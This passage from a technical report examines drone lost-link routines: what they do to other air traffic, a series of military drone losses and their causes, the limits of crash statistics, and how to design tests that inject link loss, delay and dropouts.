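Several people set these levels before launch. Designers fix the logic, including thresholds such as the 50 knots, and mission planners and crew supply values such as a home point or an emergency route. In US civil airspace, the FAA is also involved. *UAS Contingency Management*, by Fern, Rorie and Shively, describes lost-link procedures that operators agreed with the FAA for each aircraft and mission. Because the work is divided, a value that meets one group's standards can be wrong by another's. Testers should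 therefore run the routine with the file the crew will load, as well as with the manufacturer's example.

### What the routines do to other traffic

In a study for NASA, Fern and colleagues tested procedures that operators were then using. Twelve retired controllers who had worked the real Southern California airspace managed a busy simulated sector of it containing one drone modelled on the MQ-1 Predator. Each worked ten 17-minute runs, two in each of five conditions. In one condition, nothing went wrong. In three, the drone lost its link and either turned for home after one minute, did so after eight minutes, or kept to its course but changed altitude by 1,000 feet. In the fifth, it had an oil-pressure failure and made an emergency landing inside the sector.

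The researchers found no significant difference on any objective measure, though they had expected sudden, large manoeuvres to do the most harm. Controllers let aircraft come closer than 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) and 1,000 feet an average of 0.60 times per run. This average was highest when the drone turned back after one minute (0.83) and lowest for the emergency landing (0.46). Controllers took between 57.5 and 62.7 seconds to accept an aircraft from the next sector, and other aircraft took between 458 and 466 seconds to cross. Workload ratings also varied little, and were highest when nothing went wrong.

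But when the controllers were asked to rank the procedures, they put continuing on course first, then the eight-minute return, the one-minute return and the emergency landing. They gave the same order for safety, efficiency and workload.

With 12 people and so few separation losses, the study could easily have missed a real difference between 0.83 and 0.46, so the null result doesn't prove that the routine is unimportant. Fern and colleagues add that these controllers were unusually skilled, and that the study had no run without a drone and no deliberately disruptive procedure to show whether its measures could detect one.

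The later study by Sakakeeny and colleagues did find a procedure that looked bad. They simulated 99 flights by a Cessna 208 cargo aircraft into Fort Worth Alliance, with eleven flights, ten minutes apart, on each of nine routes. The simulation also replayed about 4,700 flights recorded on 18 January 2022. For each simulated Cessna flight, they counted the other aircraft that came within 1,000 feet vertically and either 5 or 3 nautical miles horizontally. The table gives the median for each route, with the 5-mile count first.

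| Direction of arrival | Keeps to its flight plan | Follows the lost-link procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Northwest | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Southwest | 6 / 2 | 4 / 3 |
| Northeast | 6 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Southeast | 7 / 5 | 8 / 6 |
| Southeast, detour round the busy area | not tested | 4 / 3 |

The standard procedure sent the aircraft coming from the southeast straight over Dallas-Fort Worth International, one of the world's busiest airports. That route was perfectly predictable, but it was the worst of the nine. The detour halved the count but made the flight longer. Elsewhere the procedure made little difference at 3 miles, and from the southwest it was slightly worse than keeping to the flight plan. All the flights were on a single morning, and counts on the same route could range from zero to eight, so a difference of one between medians means little.

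The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. The recorded aircraft in the Fort Worth simulation could not move out of the way, so the counts measure how much work a route would create for controllers. The Southern California figures measure what was left after skilled controllers had done that work. A poor route may well create extra work that good controllers can handle, at least until they have too much else to do.

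### Fixed routines or new plans

Some engineers want every lost-link routine fixed in advance, while others want the vehicle to make a new plan on board when it needs one.

The main argument for fixed routines is that controllers want aircraft to be predictable. An aircraft that has lost its link can signal this with transponder code 7400, but the code doesn't include its route, so controllers have to learn the route some other way. Fixed routines are also far easier to test.

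However, a fixed route can be a bad one, as at Fort Worth, or go out of date. Over hostile territory, a predictable route also helps the enemy. *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that when drones fly the same routes one after another, an adversary may take extra measures against the later ones. Its simulations assume that this doesn't happen, so they don't measure how much harm it would do.

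The evidence for replanning comes mostly from simulation. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) describes a planner for a Cessna 182 that loses engine power near Washington, D.C. The planner searches for a glide path that avoids busy air corridors and prohibited zones, which took 2.9 seconds on average on a laptop. In 1,000 test cases the search failed 18 times, and the planner fell back on a simpler method that joins turns and straight lines. The simpler method failed seven times, but at least one of the two methods found a path in every case. In the 716 cases where their paths differed clearly in exposure to traffic, the search found the less exposed path 87 per cent of the time.

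An engine failure is harder to handle than a lost link in one way, because the aircraft can only descend. But Tekaslan and Atkins assumed a steady, known wind and at least one landing site within reach, and they used a fixed map of past traffic. An aircraft out of contact may have no better information than that, and its operator cannot correct the map if it is wrong.

Replanning can also correct a wrong energy estimate. *Towards Reliable Aerial Ground Vehicle Collaboration* (2026) simulated a drone that recharges at meeting points with a ground vehicle, adding gusts and navigation errors and making the drone 15 per cent slower than its plan assumed. The drone broke its energy margin in 83 per cent of cases without replanning and in 20 per cent with it. That is still a high failure rate, and a drone without a link could not tell the ground vehicle that the meeting point had changed.

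A fixed routine seems better in shared airspace, provided that someone has checked the route against real traffic. Replanning is more useful over hostile territory, or on missions long enough for stored assumptions to become outdated. A workable compromise is to let the vehicle choose among routes that people approved before launch, and fall back on one simple routine if the planner finds no answer in time.

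### A planner that stayed on the ground

Where the planner runs matters as much as how well it plans. Lockheed Martin (2025) announced a live demonstration of an AI planner with two drones, a Stalker XE and an Alta X. When the team simulated several fuel problems on the Stalker, the planner, which ran in the ground control system, produced new plans within seconds and showed them to an operator. After the operator chose one, the planner gave the Stalker's tasks to the Alta X and ordered the Stalker back to base.

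Almost none of that would help a Stalker that had lost its link. If the downlink failed, the ground system would not detect the fuel problem. If only the uplink failed, the system could detect the problem and plan a response, but the order to return would never reach the aircraft. The Alta X might still take over the Stalker's tasks if its own link worked, and the two aircraft could then do the same job in the same place. The Stalker would have only the routine already stored on board to follow.

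Researchers could usefully repeat the trial with the link cut at three points: before the fuel warning, while the operator is choosing, and between the choice and the order. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes a related test in which researchers shut down the AI program commanding a drone in the middle of a survey. The drone was following a plan already uploaded, so it reached four more points on its route in the 4.2 minutes before a replacement program took over. The server between the program and the drone kept running and receiving the drone's progress reports, so the test covered loss of the commanding program but not loss of the radio link.

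### When home moves

Returning home is even harder for an aircraft launched from a ship, because the ship moves. At 15 knots, a ship covers 28 kilometres in an hour. If it could have gone in any direction, an aircraft that has been out of contact for an hour has about 2,400 square kilometres of sea to search. A stored home point is useless in this case, so the crew has to give the aircraft a meeting place or the ship's predicted course before launch.

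The US Navy has worked on the last part of that journey, the landing. Seapower's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026) carries a Navy statement of 14 October about live flights in which a drone flew mission tasks and landed on a moving ship without GPS or pilot control. The drone uses a camera to recognise the ship's shape and other visual cues, and software to predict the deck's rise and fall so that it can touch down smoothly. All the equipment is on the drone, so the ship does not need the expensive radar and deck gear that such landings usually require.

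An ordinary return relies on a fixed home point and working satellite navigation. This method instead assumes that the drone can get close enough to see the ship and that the camera can recognise it. Fog, darkness or a similar ship nearby could prevent the camera from doing so. The Navy doesn't give the number of landings, the success rate or the sea conditions. Flying without pilot control also doesn't mean the link was cut, and if it was still open, a crew could have stepped in. The Navy describes the software as ready for operational testing. Testers could then cut the link while the ship is out of sight, have the ship change course, and record how often the drone finds it with enough fuel left to land.

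## Where lost-link routines have failed in service

In the take-off accident of June 2021, the aircraft burned even though the software did what its designers intended. Other aircraft have failed to follow their stored routine, followed one that was out of date, or disappeared. Testers need to know which of these happened, because a trial that exposes one kind of failure can easily miss the others.

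| What went wrong | Cases | Published cause |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft did not follow its routine | MQ-9, Afghanistan, September 2009; MQ-8B, near Washington, August 2010 | None for the MQ-9; a software fault for the MQ-8B |
| The aircraft followed a routine with out-of-date data | MQ-9, Middle East, May 2017 | Radio interference and a route that nobody had updated |
| Another fault accompanied the link loss | MQ-1, April 2009; MQ-9, Lake Ontario, November 2013 | Electrical failure; loss of navigation and attitude data |
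| The aircraft vanished | MQ-1, May 2009; MQ-1B, September 2017 | None |
| Accounts conflict or are incomplete | RQ-170, Iran, December 2011; TB2, Kyiv, May 2023; S-70, Ukraine, October 2024 | None confirmed |

(Accidents that began as a crew regained or transferred control, such as the one at Nogales in 2006, come in the later section on restoration.)

### Aircraft that did not follow their routine

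On 13 September 2009 an American crew lost control of an MQ-9 on a combat mission over Afghanistan. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, the drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, so a manned aircraft brought it down in a remote northern area. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), citing a New York Times report on documents released by WikiLeaks, adds that the drone was armed and heading for Tajikistan. An F-15E hit its engine with a missile, and the ground controller, who had regained control at the last minute, steered it into a mountainside. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* calls this the first time a human pilot had to shoot down an errant drone.

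None of these accounts explains why the link failed or why the aircraft didn't fly its emergency mission home. It may have had a bad route stored, been unable to navigate, or never detected the loss, like the MQ-1B in the 2016 accident. If the leaked account is right, the aircraft could still receive and carry out commands at the end, which makes a complete electrical failure unlikely. The Air Force said a board would investigate, but none of these accounts includes the board's findings.

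Testers could check for this kind of failure by cutting the uplink, then the downlink, then both, at several points on the route. They should use radar to confirm that the aircraft turns, because its own position reports could be wrong or missing.

The 2010 case is better explained. On 2 August, the US Navy was flying an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, on a test from Patuxent River, Maryland. Operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off (FlightGlobal, 2010). The aircraft should have returned to base, but it flew about 23 miles (37 kilometres) north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators regained control after switching to another control station. The helicopter was still about 40 miles from the capital, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*.

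The Navy blamed a software fault that let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedures. It restricted flights and wrote a software fix. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an "unfortunate user action" contributed. The reports don't describe the fault or what the user did. If the fault appeared only after a particular operator action, the aircraft could pass every trial in which engineers cut the link and the operators touched nothing. Testers therefore need to repeat link-loss trials while operators do what they normally do in an emergency, such as changing control stations, resending commands and making mistakes.

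The Navy also pointed out that its MQ-8Bs had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006. That is weak evidence about the routine, since the figure doesn't show how many of those hours involved a lost link. The flight partly served the purpose of a developmental test, because it exposed a fault that engineers could then fix. But the aircraft also left its test area. The range needed a separate way to stop it, because a routine still being tested can't be relied on to keep the test safe.

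### A sound routine with an old route

On 6 May 2017, an MQ-9 was returning from a combat mission to an airfield in the Middle East, according to an accident report described by Air Force Times (2018). The landing crew had taken over, and the pilot tried to send the aircraft an updated emergency mission. The pilot had also switched off one of the aircraft's modems before landing, which cut a link to the crew, and another MQ-9 on the ground was interfering with the signal by transmitting at high power. The crew lost the downlink, and the update never reached the aircraft.

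About a minute later the crew cut the uplink, as the emergency procedure required, relying on the lost-link routine to bring the aircraft back. Instead, the aircraft flew away from the airfield along its old emergency route, which still contained every waypoint from earlier in the mission. It didn't have enough fuel to visit them all and return, and the $10.3 million aircraft crashed two hours and 13 minutes later.

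The aircraft seems to have carried out its instructions correctly, so a test of the software alone would probably have found nothing wrong. Comparing the total flying time of the stored route with the remaining fuel would have caught the problem and taken much less work. Software could repeat that check throughout the flight and warn the crew as soon as the route became too long. A full trial should cut the link just before, during and just after the handover to the landing crew, using whatever route the aircraft has stored at that moment.

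Ground trials also need a second aircraft transmitting nearby. Investigators reported on the 2017 interference in April 2018, and the June 2021 take-off accident began when interference from another aircraft on the ground cut the downlink.

Lost-link settings can cause trouble while the link is still working. Air Education and Training Command's *Road to Wings Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2020), an Air Force training handbook, describes a pilot who took over an MQ-9 at 8,500 feet and updated the heading it would follow if it lost its link. The update also applied the other stored settings, including a minimum altitude of 9,000 feet, and the aircraft began to climb. The pilot then commanded the landing configuration, which switched off the autopilot and its stall protection. The aircraft stalled, went into a spin and crashed. The link failed only during the spin. To find this hazard, testers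 have to check what the aircraft does when a crew changes the settings in flight.

### When losing the link is a symptom

The same handbook describes an MQ-9 that lost its link when it struck power lines. Someone who saw only "lost link" in the record of that crash could easily think the lost link had caused it.

An MQ-1 Predator was lost on 20 April 2009 after its crew lost the downlink and could not restore it, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). Searchers found the wreckage the next day, downwind of the last reported position. The board president concluded that the electrical system had failed catastrophically, most likely because of a short circuit on the 28-volt power lines. An aircraft cannot follow a stored route if its flight computer or controls have no power. Cutting the radio signal in a test would not have exposed this fault.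 Engineers would have had to make the power circuits fail one at a time and record which functions still worked.

An MQ-9 Reaper crashed into Lake Ontario on 12 November 2013 after starting its lost-link routine. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *System Malfunctions Led to Reaper Crash* reports that its satellite navigation had failed, as had its inertial navigation, which works out position from the aircraft's own movements. The autopilot was also receiving invalid data about the aircraft's *attitude* (how its nose and wings are tilted). The crew had begun the emergency checklist and were turning the aircraft around when they lost the link. The Reaper then began its stored return route, attempted a right turn on autopilot, rolled upside down and entered an unrecoverable flat spin.

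The Air Force credited the return route with keeping the aircraft away from populated areas. But every routine that keeps an aircraft flying relies on the autopilot having valid attitude data. It isn't clear that the crew could have prevented the crash even with a working link.

To find the problem, a test would have had to cut the link and fail the sensors in the same run. Testing either fault alone would have missed it. Combining each of 20 other faults with the 25 combinations of mission phase and link condition described earlier gives 500 cases. That is far too many dangerous flights, but a simulator could run them easily. For a case like Lake Ontario, engineers would want to know whether the software rejects the bad data before it commands a turn, and what it does if no good data remain.

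### Aircraft that vanished

On 4 September 2017 an MQ-1B was flying normally at 13,000 feet, about 16 hours into a mission in the US Central Command area. A new crew took over in the same control station, and within a minute they lost both video and command. US Air Force investigators found that the aircraft should have flown the emergency mission that a pilot had entered. Radar controllers and a nearby fighter searched around its last known position and along the emergency route, but none of them could identify it with certainty, and nobody ever found the wreckage.

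The investigators found no fault in the control station or in anything the crew did, although the timing of the crew change looks suspicious. They also found no sign of a malfunction on the aircraft in the station's logs. The board president gave the cause as a lost link and a failure to restore it "for unknown reasons".

That account describes what the crew saw but doesn't explain why the aircraft was lost. An aircraft that has only lost its link should fly home. Either the same fault disabled both the link and the routine, or something else also went wrong. A power failure like the one in April 2009, a bad stored route or a navigation fault could explain the loss.

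The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) covers a very similar loss on 13 May 2009. The downlink failed, the aircraft never returned and no one found a crash site. The board president ruled out weather, icing, the crew, fuel starvation and maintenance, but could not find a cause. The April aircraft, lost three weeks earlier, had also lost its downlink first, but investigators could explain that loss because they had the wreckage. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War zones* (2014), a shortened version of a Washington Post investigation, mentions several other military drones that disappeared at cruising altitude.

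Testers can't design a trial around an unknown cause, but a small tracker can make the next disappearance easier to explain. With its own battery, antenna and satellite connection, it would keep reporting the aircraft's position after the main systems failed. Testers could cut the aircraft's main power on the ground and check that the tracker still works. Over hostile territory, a tracker might reveal the aircraft to an enemy, so an air force may reasonably fit one only for trials and flights in safer areas.

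### The RQ-170 in Iran

In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret stealth surveillance drone, on state television. The drone was largely intact, with a dent in its left wing, and banners hid its underside. How it came down is still disputed.

An unnamed Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, that Iranian specialists had cut the drone's link and then deceived its satellite navigation, so that it landed in Iran as though it were at its base in Afghanistan. He said its underside was damaged because the two sites differed in altitude by a few metres. US officials blamed a malfunction, but had not explained how Iran obtained the aircraft in such good condition. Goldsmith (2011) doubted the Iranian claim in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* and reported that one unnamed official had called it "ludicrous".

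The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) raises two technical doubts about the Iranian account. The site's editor, David Cenciotti, writes that an RQ-170 that loses its link should circle until contact returns or its fuel runs out, and would not land by itself. The account also implies that such an important aircraft relied on satellite navigation alone, with no inertial system to reveal a false position. Cenciotti still thinks Iran played some part, since it knew where to find the aircraft. He suggests that jamming broke the link and that the drone came down when its fuel ran out. He speculates that it may have had a parachute.

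The doubt about landing counts seriously against the Iranian account but isn't decisive, because the aircraft's design was highly classified and outsiders could not check its routine. The Monitor also cited Western experts who thought the scenario plausible. A malfunction could explain the lost link and the wrong course, but not the aircraft's good condition. The public evidence doesn't settle whether Iran interfered with the link or the navigation, let alone establish that Iran took control of the landing.

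Testers should try any return routine that depends on satellite navigation with the link and the navigation failing together. The Lake Ontario aircraft lost both without any enemy action, so the case for this test doesn't depend on the Iranian story. The test should simulate a false position as well as a missing one. Software can easily detect a missing position, but an aircraft with a false one may appear to follow its route exactly while flying somewhere else.

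### Cases since 2023

On the evening of 4 May 2023, Ukrainian forces shot down one of their own Bayraktar TB2 drones over Kyiv. Ukrainska Pravda's *Bayraktar drone out of control was shot down over Kyiv* (2023) quotes the Air Force as saying that the drone had lost control during a scheduled flight and was a danger to the city. The Air Force thought a technical malfunction was the likely cause, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Air Force reports destroying Ukrainian Bayraktar drone that lost control over Kyiv* (2023). "Lost control" could mean a broken link, a jammed control surface or a failed autopilot, so we can't tell whether the lost-link routine failed or had no lost link to respond to.

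Russia's S-70 Okhotnik is a stealth combat drone that weighs more than 20 tonnes. On 5 October 2024 footage appeared of a manned Russian aircraft, apparently an Su-57 fighter, shooting one down with a missile about 20 kilometres from the front line in eastern Ukraine. BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* reports that analysts thought the Russians had lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming, and had destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. Neither government had commented officially. Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, reports that unnamed Russian defence officials told Russian news channels the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight. Photographs of what looked like a glide bomb in the wreckage suggest that it was on a combat mission instead, though it could still have malfunctioned.

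A Ukrainian aviation expert told the BBC that the Su-57 may have been relaying signals from a ground station to the drone. If so, the link had two stages, and either could have failed. A trial of a fighter and drone linked this way would need to cut each stage separately and test whether the fighter's pilot could take control of the drone when the ground station lost contact.

The reports from 2026 add no confirmed lost-link failure, and in one of the accidents the link held. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) describes how a crew remotely flew an MQ-9 for nearly ten minutes without engine power before a forced landing. *Japanese Global Hawk drone splashes down in crash* (Arthur, 2026) reports that a surveillance drone nosedived into the Sea of Japan in September, but the nosedive alone doesn't show whether or when the link failed. *81 US military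 fighters, helicopters, and drones have been lost or damaged* (Nieberg, 2026) covers a congressional count of American losses in the Iran war. That total includes both crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and both accidents and enemy strikes, so it can't be used to count lost links.

### How often does a lost link end in a crash?

The most useful published figure comes from a Washington Post investigation of American military drone crashes, which found that a link was disrupted or lost in more than a quarter of the worst crashes, according to the Daily Herald's reprint. The Post counted 418 major crashes between September 2001 and the end of 2013, according to AFP's *More than 400 US military drones lost in crashes* (2014). Of these, 194 were Class A, the most serious category. If "worst" means Class A, a link was disrupted or lost in at least 49 crashes. But that number may include crashes in which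 the accident itself cut the link, as happened with the Predator that had the short circuit.

Drone Wars UK's *Accidents Will Happen* (2019) covers 254 crashes of large military drones around the world between 2009 and 2018, about two a month. The group, which campaigns on the use of armed drones, found that 64 per cent happened in mid-flight, 20 per cent on landing and 8 per cent on take-off. It had some details of the cause for only 56 per cent, and most of those details came from American reports. The share due to lost links is therefore very uncertain. If, for example, a quarter of the explained crashes involved the link, the share for all 254 could be anywhere from 14 to 58 per cent.

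Brief labels also hide the role of the link. In its list of crashes, Drone Wars UK marks only one from 2018 to June 2024 as "lost link", a drone that the European border agency Frontex lost off Crete in August 2023. Three MQ-9 accidents in that period also involved a lost uplink (Kuwait in 2020, the take-off of June 2021 and Kanoya in 2023), but they are listed simply as take-off or landing accidents. The U.S. Air Force board on the Kanoya crash named two causes, the loss of the uplink and the crew's failure to carry out the go-around procedure, so a table with room for one cause per crash would have to omit one of them. Task & Purpose reported that 12 Reapers had been lost in non-combat accidents since 2021, and that investigators blamed mechanical failures and pilots' mistakes. Some of those mistakes may well have followed a lost link.

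Crash rates are easier to find than causes. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* reports four Class A mishaps for the MQ-9 in fiscal 2017, over a record 292,000 flight hours, or about 1.4 per 100,000 hours. The aircraft with the out-of-date route crashed that year and was presumably one of the four. The article lists lost links as one of several main causes of Predator and Reaper mishaps.

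These figures don't show how likely a lost-link routine is to fail, because investigators normally examine only flights that end in damage. An aircraft that loses its link, flies home and lands has no accident to report. An Air Force official told Inside Defense that a lost link doesn't necessarily mean a loss of control, but didn't say how many aircraft had returned successfully.

Crash figures can't show how reliable a lost-link routine is without a count of how often the link was lost. Suppose that one of the four mishaps in 2017 was a failure of the routine. If the fleet lost a link once in every 100 flight hours, it had 2,920 lost links that year and the routine failed in one of them. At one lost link in every 10,000 hours, there were only about 29, and one failure among those would be a poor record.

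The public record also leaves out some failures. The Fire Scout damaged nothing, and the public probably learned of its flight only because it was heading towards Washington. A drone that took a wrong turn over an empty desert and responded to its crew again ten minutes later might never be reported. Some crashes are missing because they are secret, and others because the investigation isn't finished. The Kanoya board finished its work in May 2025, 21 months after the accident. Accident reports are therefore good evidence of how a routine can fail, but they can't show how often it does. To measure that, an air force would have to record every lost link, including the uneventful ones, and publish the total alongside the number of times the aircraft did something it shouldn't have.

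## Causing link loss, delay and dropouts in a trial

Testers can count the failures of a lost-link routine directly if they cause the link losses themselves. They can do this thousands of times in a simulator for little more than the cost of electricity, but may manage only a few runs a day with a real aircraft over a test range.

### Five ways to break a link

*A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) describes four usual stages of testing: software alone in a simulation, real hardware connected to a simulation, controlled flights, and flights in the field. Testers can cause link loss at every stage. The guide also says that many commercial developers still test only with real flights because they lack time, money or equipment.

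The cheapest method is to run the flight software on an ordinary computer, with a small program that drops or delays messages between the simulated aircraft and control station. No real aircraft can crash, and testers can cut the link at exactly the same moment in every run. This works well for exposing logic errors, such as a timer that never starts. However, the results are only as realistic as the simulated link, and a fixed delay poorly imitates a busy radio channel. *FlyNetSim* (2018) improves on a fixed delay by connecting a network simulator to the ArduPilot autopilot. A control message crossed the simulated Wi-Fi network in about 0.24 milliseconds with no other users, and the delay varied more as more users competed for the channel.

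The next step is to connect the real flight computer to a simulation that supplies its sensor readings and responds to its commands. The antennas and the air are still simulated. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Research on Damage Analysis of Key Parts of UAV Flight Control System*, used this kind of rig to inject faults of different sizes into a drone's parts and record the effect on its flight. In a link-loss test, the rig could reveal that the processor is too busy with other work to start the lost-link routine on time.

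With the whole vehicle on the ground, testers can switch off the control station's transmitter or fit an *attenuator*, a device that weakens the signal by a known amount. The attenuator is more informative because the real radios lose some messages and repeat others as the signal weakens. Testers can also measure how weak the signal is when the vehicle and the control station each declare the link lost. But a ground test can't show whether an aircraft would get home, or how the link is affected when the aircraft banks and its wing blocks the antenna.

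In flight, testers can leave the radios on and have a test network withhold messages, as the "white force network" did in the CODE drone trials run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The aircraft then flies its lost-link routine, and the testers can let messages through again if something goes wrong. However, the radio still receives a strong signal, so software that uses signal strength to help assess the link may respond differently than it would to a real loss.

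Live interference on a range is the most realistic method and the most expensive. In late June 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, held a four-day trial in Alaska where five companies tested drones and radios against simulated jamming of navigation and control links. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports that most of the companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. They struggled at first to follow routes and keep track of targets, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was immature. Testers can separate those two causes only if the same drone also flies the same route without jamming.

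Tests that interfere with GPS or communications also need permission. The US Defense Department, the FAA and the Federal Communications Commission all have approval processes for them, and most small companies can't get access to a suitable range. Contact may not return when the interference is switched off. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, 2022), written at the University of Massachusetts Lowell for the US Army, includes among the possible outcomes a drone that cannot reconnect until someone restarts it. This is another reason to have a separate way to stop the aircraft.

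### Scripting loss, delay and dropouts separately

Tools for testing computer networks have separate settings for each kind of fault. *ChaosEater* (2025), a system that deliberately breaks cloud software to see how it copes, has settings for message loss, delay, variation in delay and reordering. It can also set how strongly each loss depends on the one before. Raising this setting from zero to a high value turns scattered losses into runs, similar to those in the two-state link model described earlier. A vehicle test needs a separate set of all these controls for the uplink and the downlink.

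The settings have to be separate because the same fault can be harmless in one mode and dangerous in another. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025) gives the example of a 300-millisecond delay, which might not affect an automated mapping flight but can make manual control erratic and dangerous.

A script for link loss has to specify which direction of the link to cut, when to cut it and for how long. For delay, it has to specify the average and the spread. The spread can matter more, because commands delayed by different amounts can arrive out of order. Suppose a station sends "turn left" and, 0.1 seconds later, "turn right". If the first command takes 0.5 seconds to arrive and the second takes 0.2, the vehicle receives "turn left" last. Unless its software checks the order in which the station sent the commands, it will end up following the older one.

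Delay can also rise suddenly. *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that used two synchronised stopwatches to measure video delay. Testers placed one in front of a drone's camera and the other beside the operator's screen, then filmed the screen and the second stopwatch together. Video from the Skydio X2D arrived 0.18 seconds late through four interior walls, and almost 8 seconds late through those walls and a concrete one. A script that raised the delay smoothly would not reproduce that jump.

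For dropouts, testers should choose durations just above and below each threshold in the software. The *DesCert* drone design has 3-second and 5-second thresholds, so a script might use outages of 2.9 and 3.1 seconds separated by 4.9 and 5.1 seconds of contact, repeated until the strike counter should have reached three.

A clean, permanent cut in both directions is the easiest kind of link loss for a vehicle to handle. Its timer expires once, and its lost-link routine runs to the end. No late command conflicts with the routine, the vehicle and the operator both soon detect the loss, and the software never has to decide whether to give control back. A vehicle could therefore pass this test despite serious faults in how it handles repeated dropouts, late commands, one-way link loss and the return of control.

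### How many runs a trial needs

Suppose a test plan varies four things:

- 7 mission phases: take-off, climb, transit, task, weapon release, return and landing
- 6 link conditions: no uplink, no downlink, neither, delay, dropouts and scattered message loss
- 4 second faults: none, no satellite navigation, a false satellite position and invalid attitude data
- 3 autonomy modes: steered by hand, following a stored route and choosing a route on board.

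That makes 7 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 504 combinations. If that is too many runs, testers can instead test every pair of conditions together at least once. The Lake Ontario crash involved such a pair, a lost link and invalid attitude data.

Each run contains one phase and one link condition. There are 42 pairs of those, so a plan needs at least 42 runs, and in this case 42 are enough. Number the phases from 0 to 6 and the link conditions from 0 to 5, run each pair once, and add the two numbers. The remainder after dividing the sum by 4 selects the second fault, and the remainder after dividing it by 3 selects the autonomy mode. All 145 possible pairs then occur. By the same reasoning, covering every triple takes at least 7 × 6 × 4 = 168 runs, and again that minimum is achievable. (If some combinations are impossible for a particular vehicle, the plan needs adjusting.)

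A plan like this tests each combination at only one moment, and the result can depend on the timing. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, simulated an operator trying to take control of a drone during take-off. The drone ignored every request made within the first second, 65 per cent of those made after 1 to 5 seconds, and none of those made after 5 to 10 seconds, so a single run at seven seconds would have missed the failure.

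Their simulator completed 11,160 tests in 248 hours on one desktop computer, or one every 80 seconds. At that rate, all 504 combinations would take about 11 hours, so there is little reason to test only pairs in simulation. The spare time is better spent repeating each combination at different moments. Plans that cover only pairs or triples are more useful for hardware rigs and live flights.

### What to simulate and what to fly

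Simulation can screen any combination whose outcome depends mainly on software, such as which routine starts when a lost link and low fuel call for different actions. It is weaker when the outcome depends on hard-to-model physical details. A take-off or landing depends on tyres, gusts and how the radio signal reflects off the ground. A weapon release depends on mechanical parts and how the aircraft responds to a sudden loss of weight. These phases also leave the least time to recover from a mistake, so they should get a large share of the live runs. Testers can start with slow taxiing and inert weapons, and keep a safety link that the injection equipment can't interrupt.

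Chambers and colleagues checked their simulator by trying to reproduce six of its failures with a real six-rotor drone. Four happened again, and in one of them the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. The two that didn't both involved the drone's response to crossing the boundary of its permitted area. Four out of six is a reasonable match, but because all six cases had already failed in simulation, the flights can't show how often the simulator passes something that would fail in the air. Testers would also have to fly a sample of the cases that passed in simulation to find that out.

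### The DECISIVE link tests

The same university's later *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (Norton, Donoghue and Gavriel, 2025) gives the most detailed public results for small military drones. It covers eight drones, but the link tests, flown at Fort Devens, Massachusetts, in May 2023, included only five. The testers left out the Cleo Dronut for safety reasons, the Black Hornet 3 was unavailable, and the Teal Golden Eagle was not working.

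Testers put markers every 100 metres along a 1,200-metre line. At each one, they rated the control connection and the video as good, bad or absent. The operator then made the drone turn, tilt, climb and descend, moved its camera, and tried to read a target on the ground. The drone's range was the last marker at which all of these tasks succeeded. In a second test, the operator flew the drone to that distance and ordered it to return home, and testers measured how far from its starting point it landed.

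| Drone | Range | Markers with a bad control connection | Landing error after the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot ANAFI USA GOV | 1,200 m | None | 0 m |
| Skydio X2D | 1,200 m | 800 and 900 m | 2 m with GPS, 41 m by camera |
| Lumenier Nighthawk V3 | 1,200 m | None | Has no automatic return |
| Vantage Vesper | 700 m | 300 to 700 m | 1 m |
| Flyability Elios 2 GOV | 600 m | 200 to 600 m | Has no automatic return |

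The 1,200-metre figures are minimums, because the test range ended there. The third column is more useful for planning a link-loss test, because it shows connections behaving differently from a clean cut. The Vesper still flew properly for 400 metres with a bad connection, and the X2D's connection got worse and then recovered as it flew further away.

The return test measures whether a drone can carry out a return, but not whether it would start one by itself when it loses its link, because the operator gave the order over a working link. A run of the link test can end with the connection failing, but the procedure has no entry for what the drone does next.

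In earlier indoor tests, the team interfered with the signal while a drone was on the ground, hovering or turning on the spot. They recorded whether it landed by itself and whether it kept carrying out the last command. During the hover test, one drone, the Vesper, received very few of its pilot's inputs. It got stuck climbing, veered left and then right, hit a wall and broke apart. Because some commands still reached it, a test that cut them all off might not have produced the same failure.

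### What automated testing has found

Researchers have written programs that automatically devise and run simulated tests. Most of this work concerns the open-source autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot. Military aircraft may not have the same faults as these autopilots, but they could easily have faults of the same kinds.

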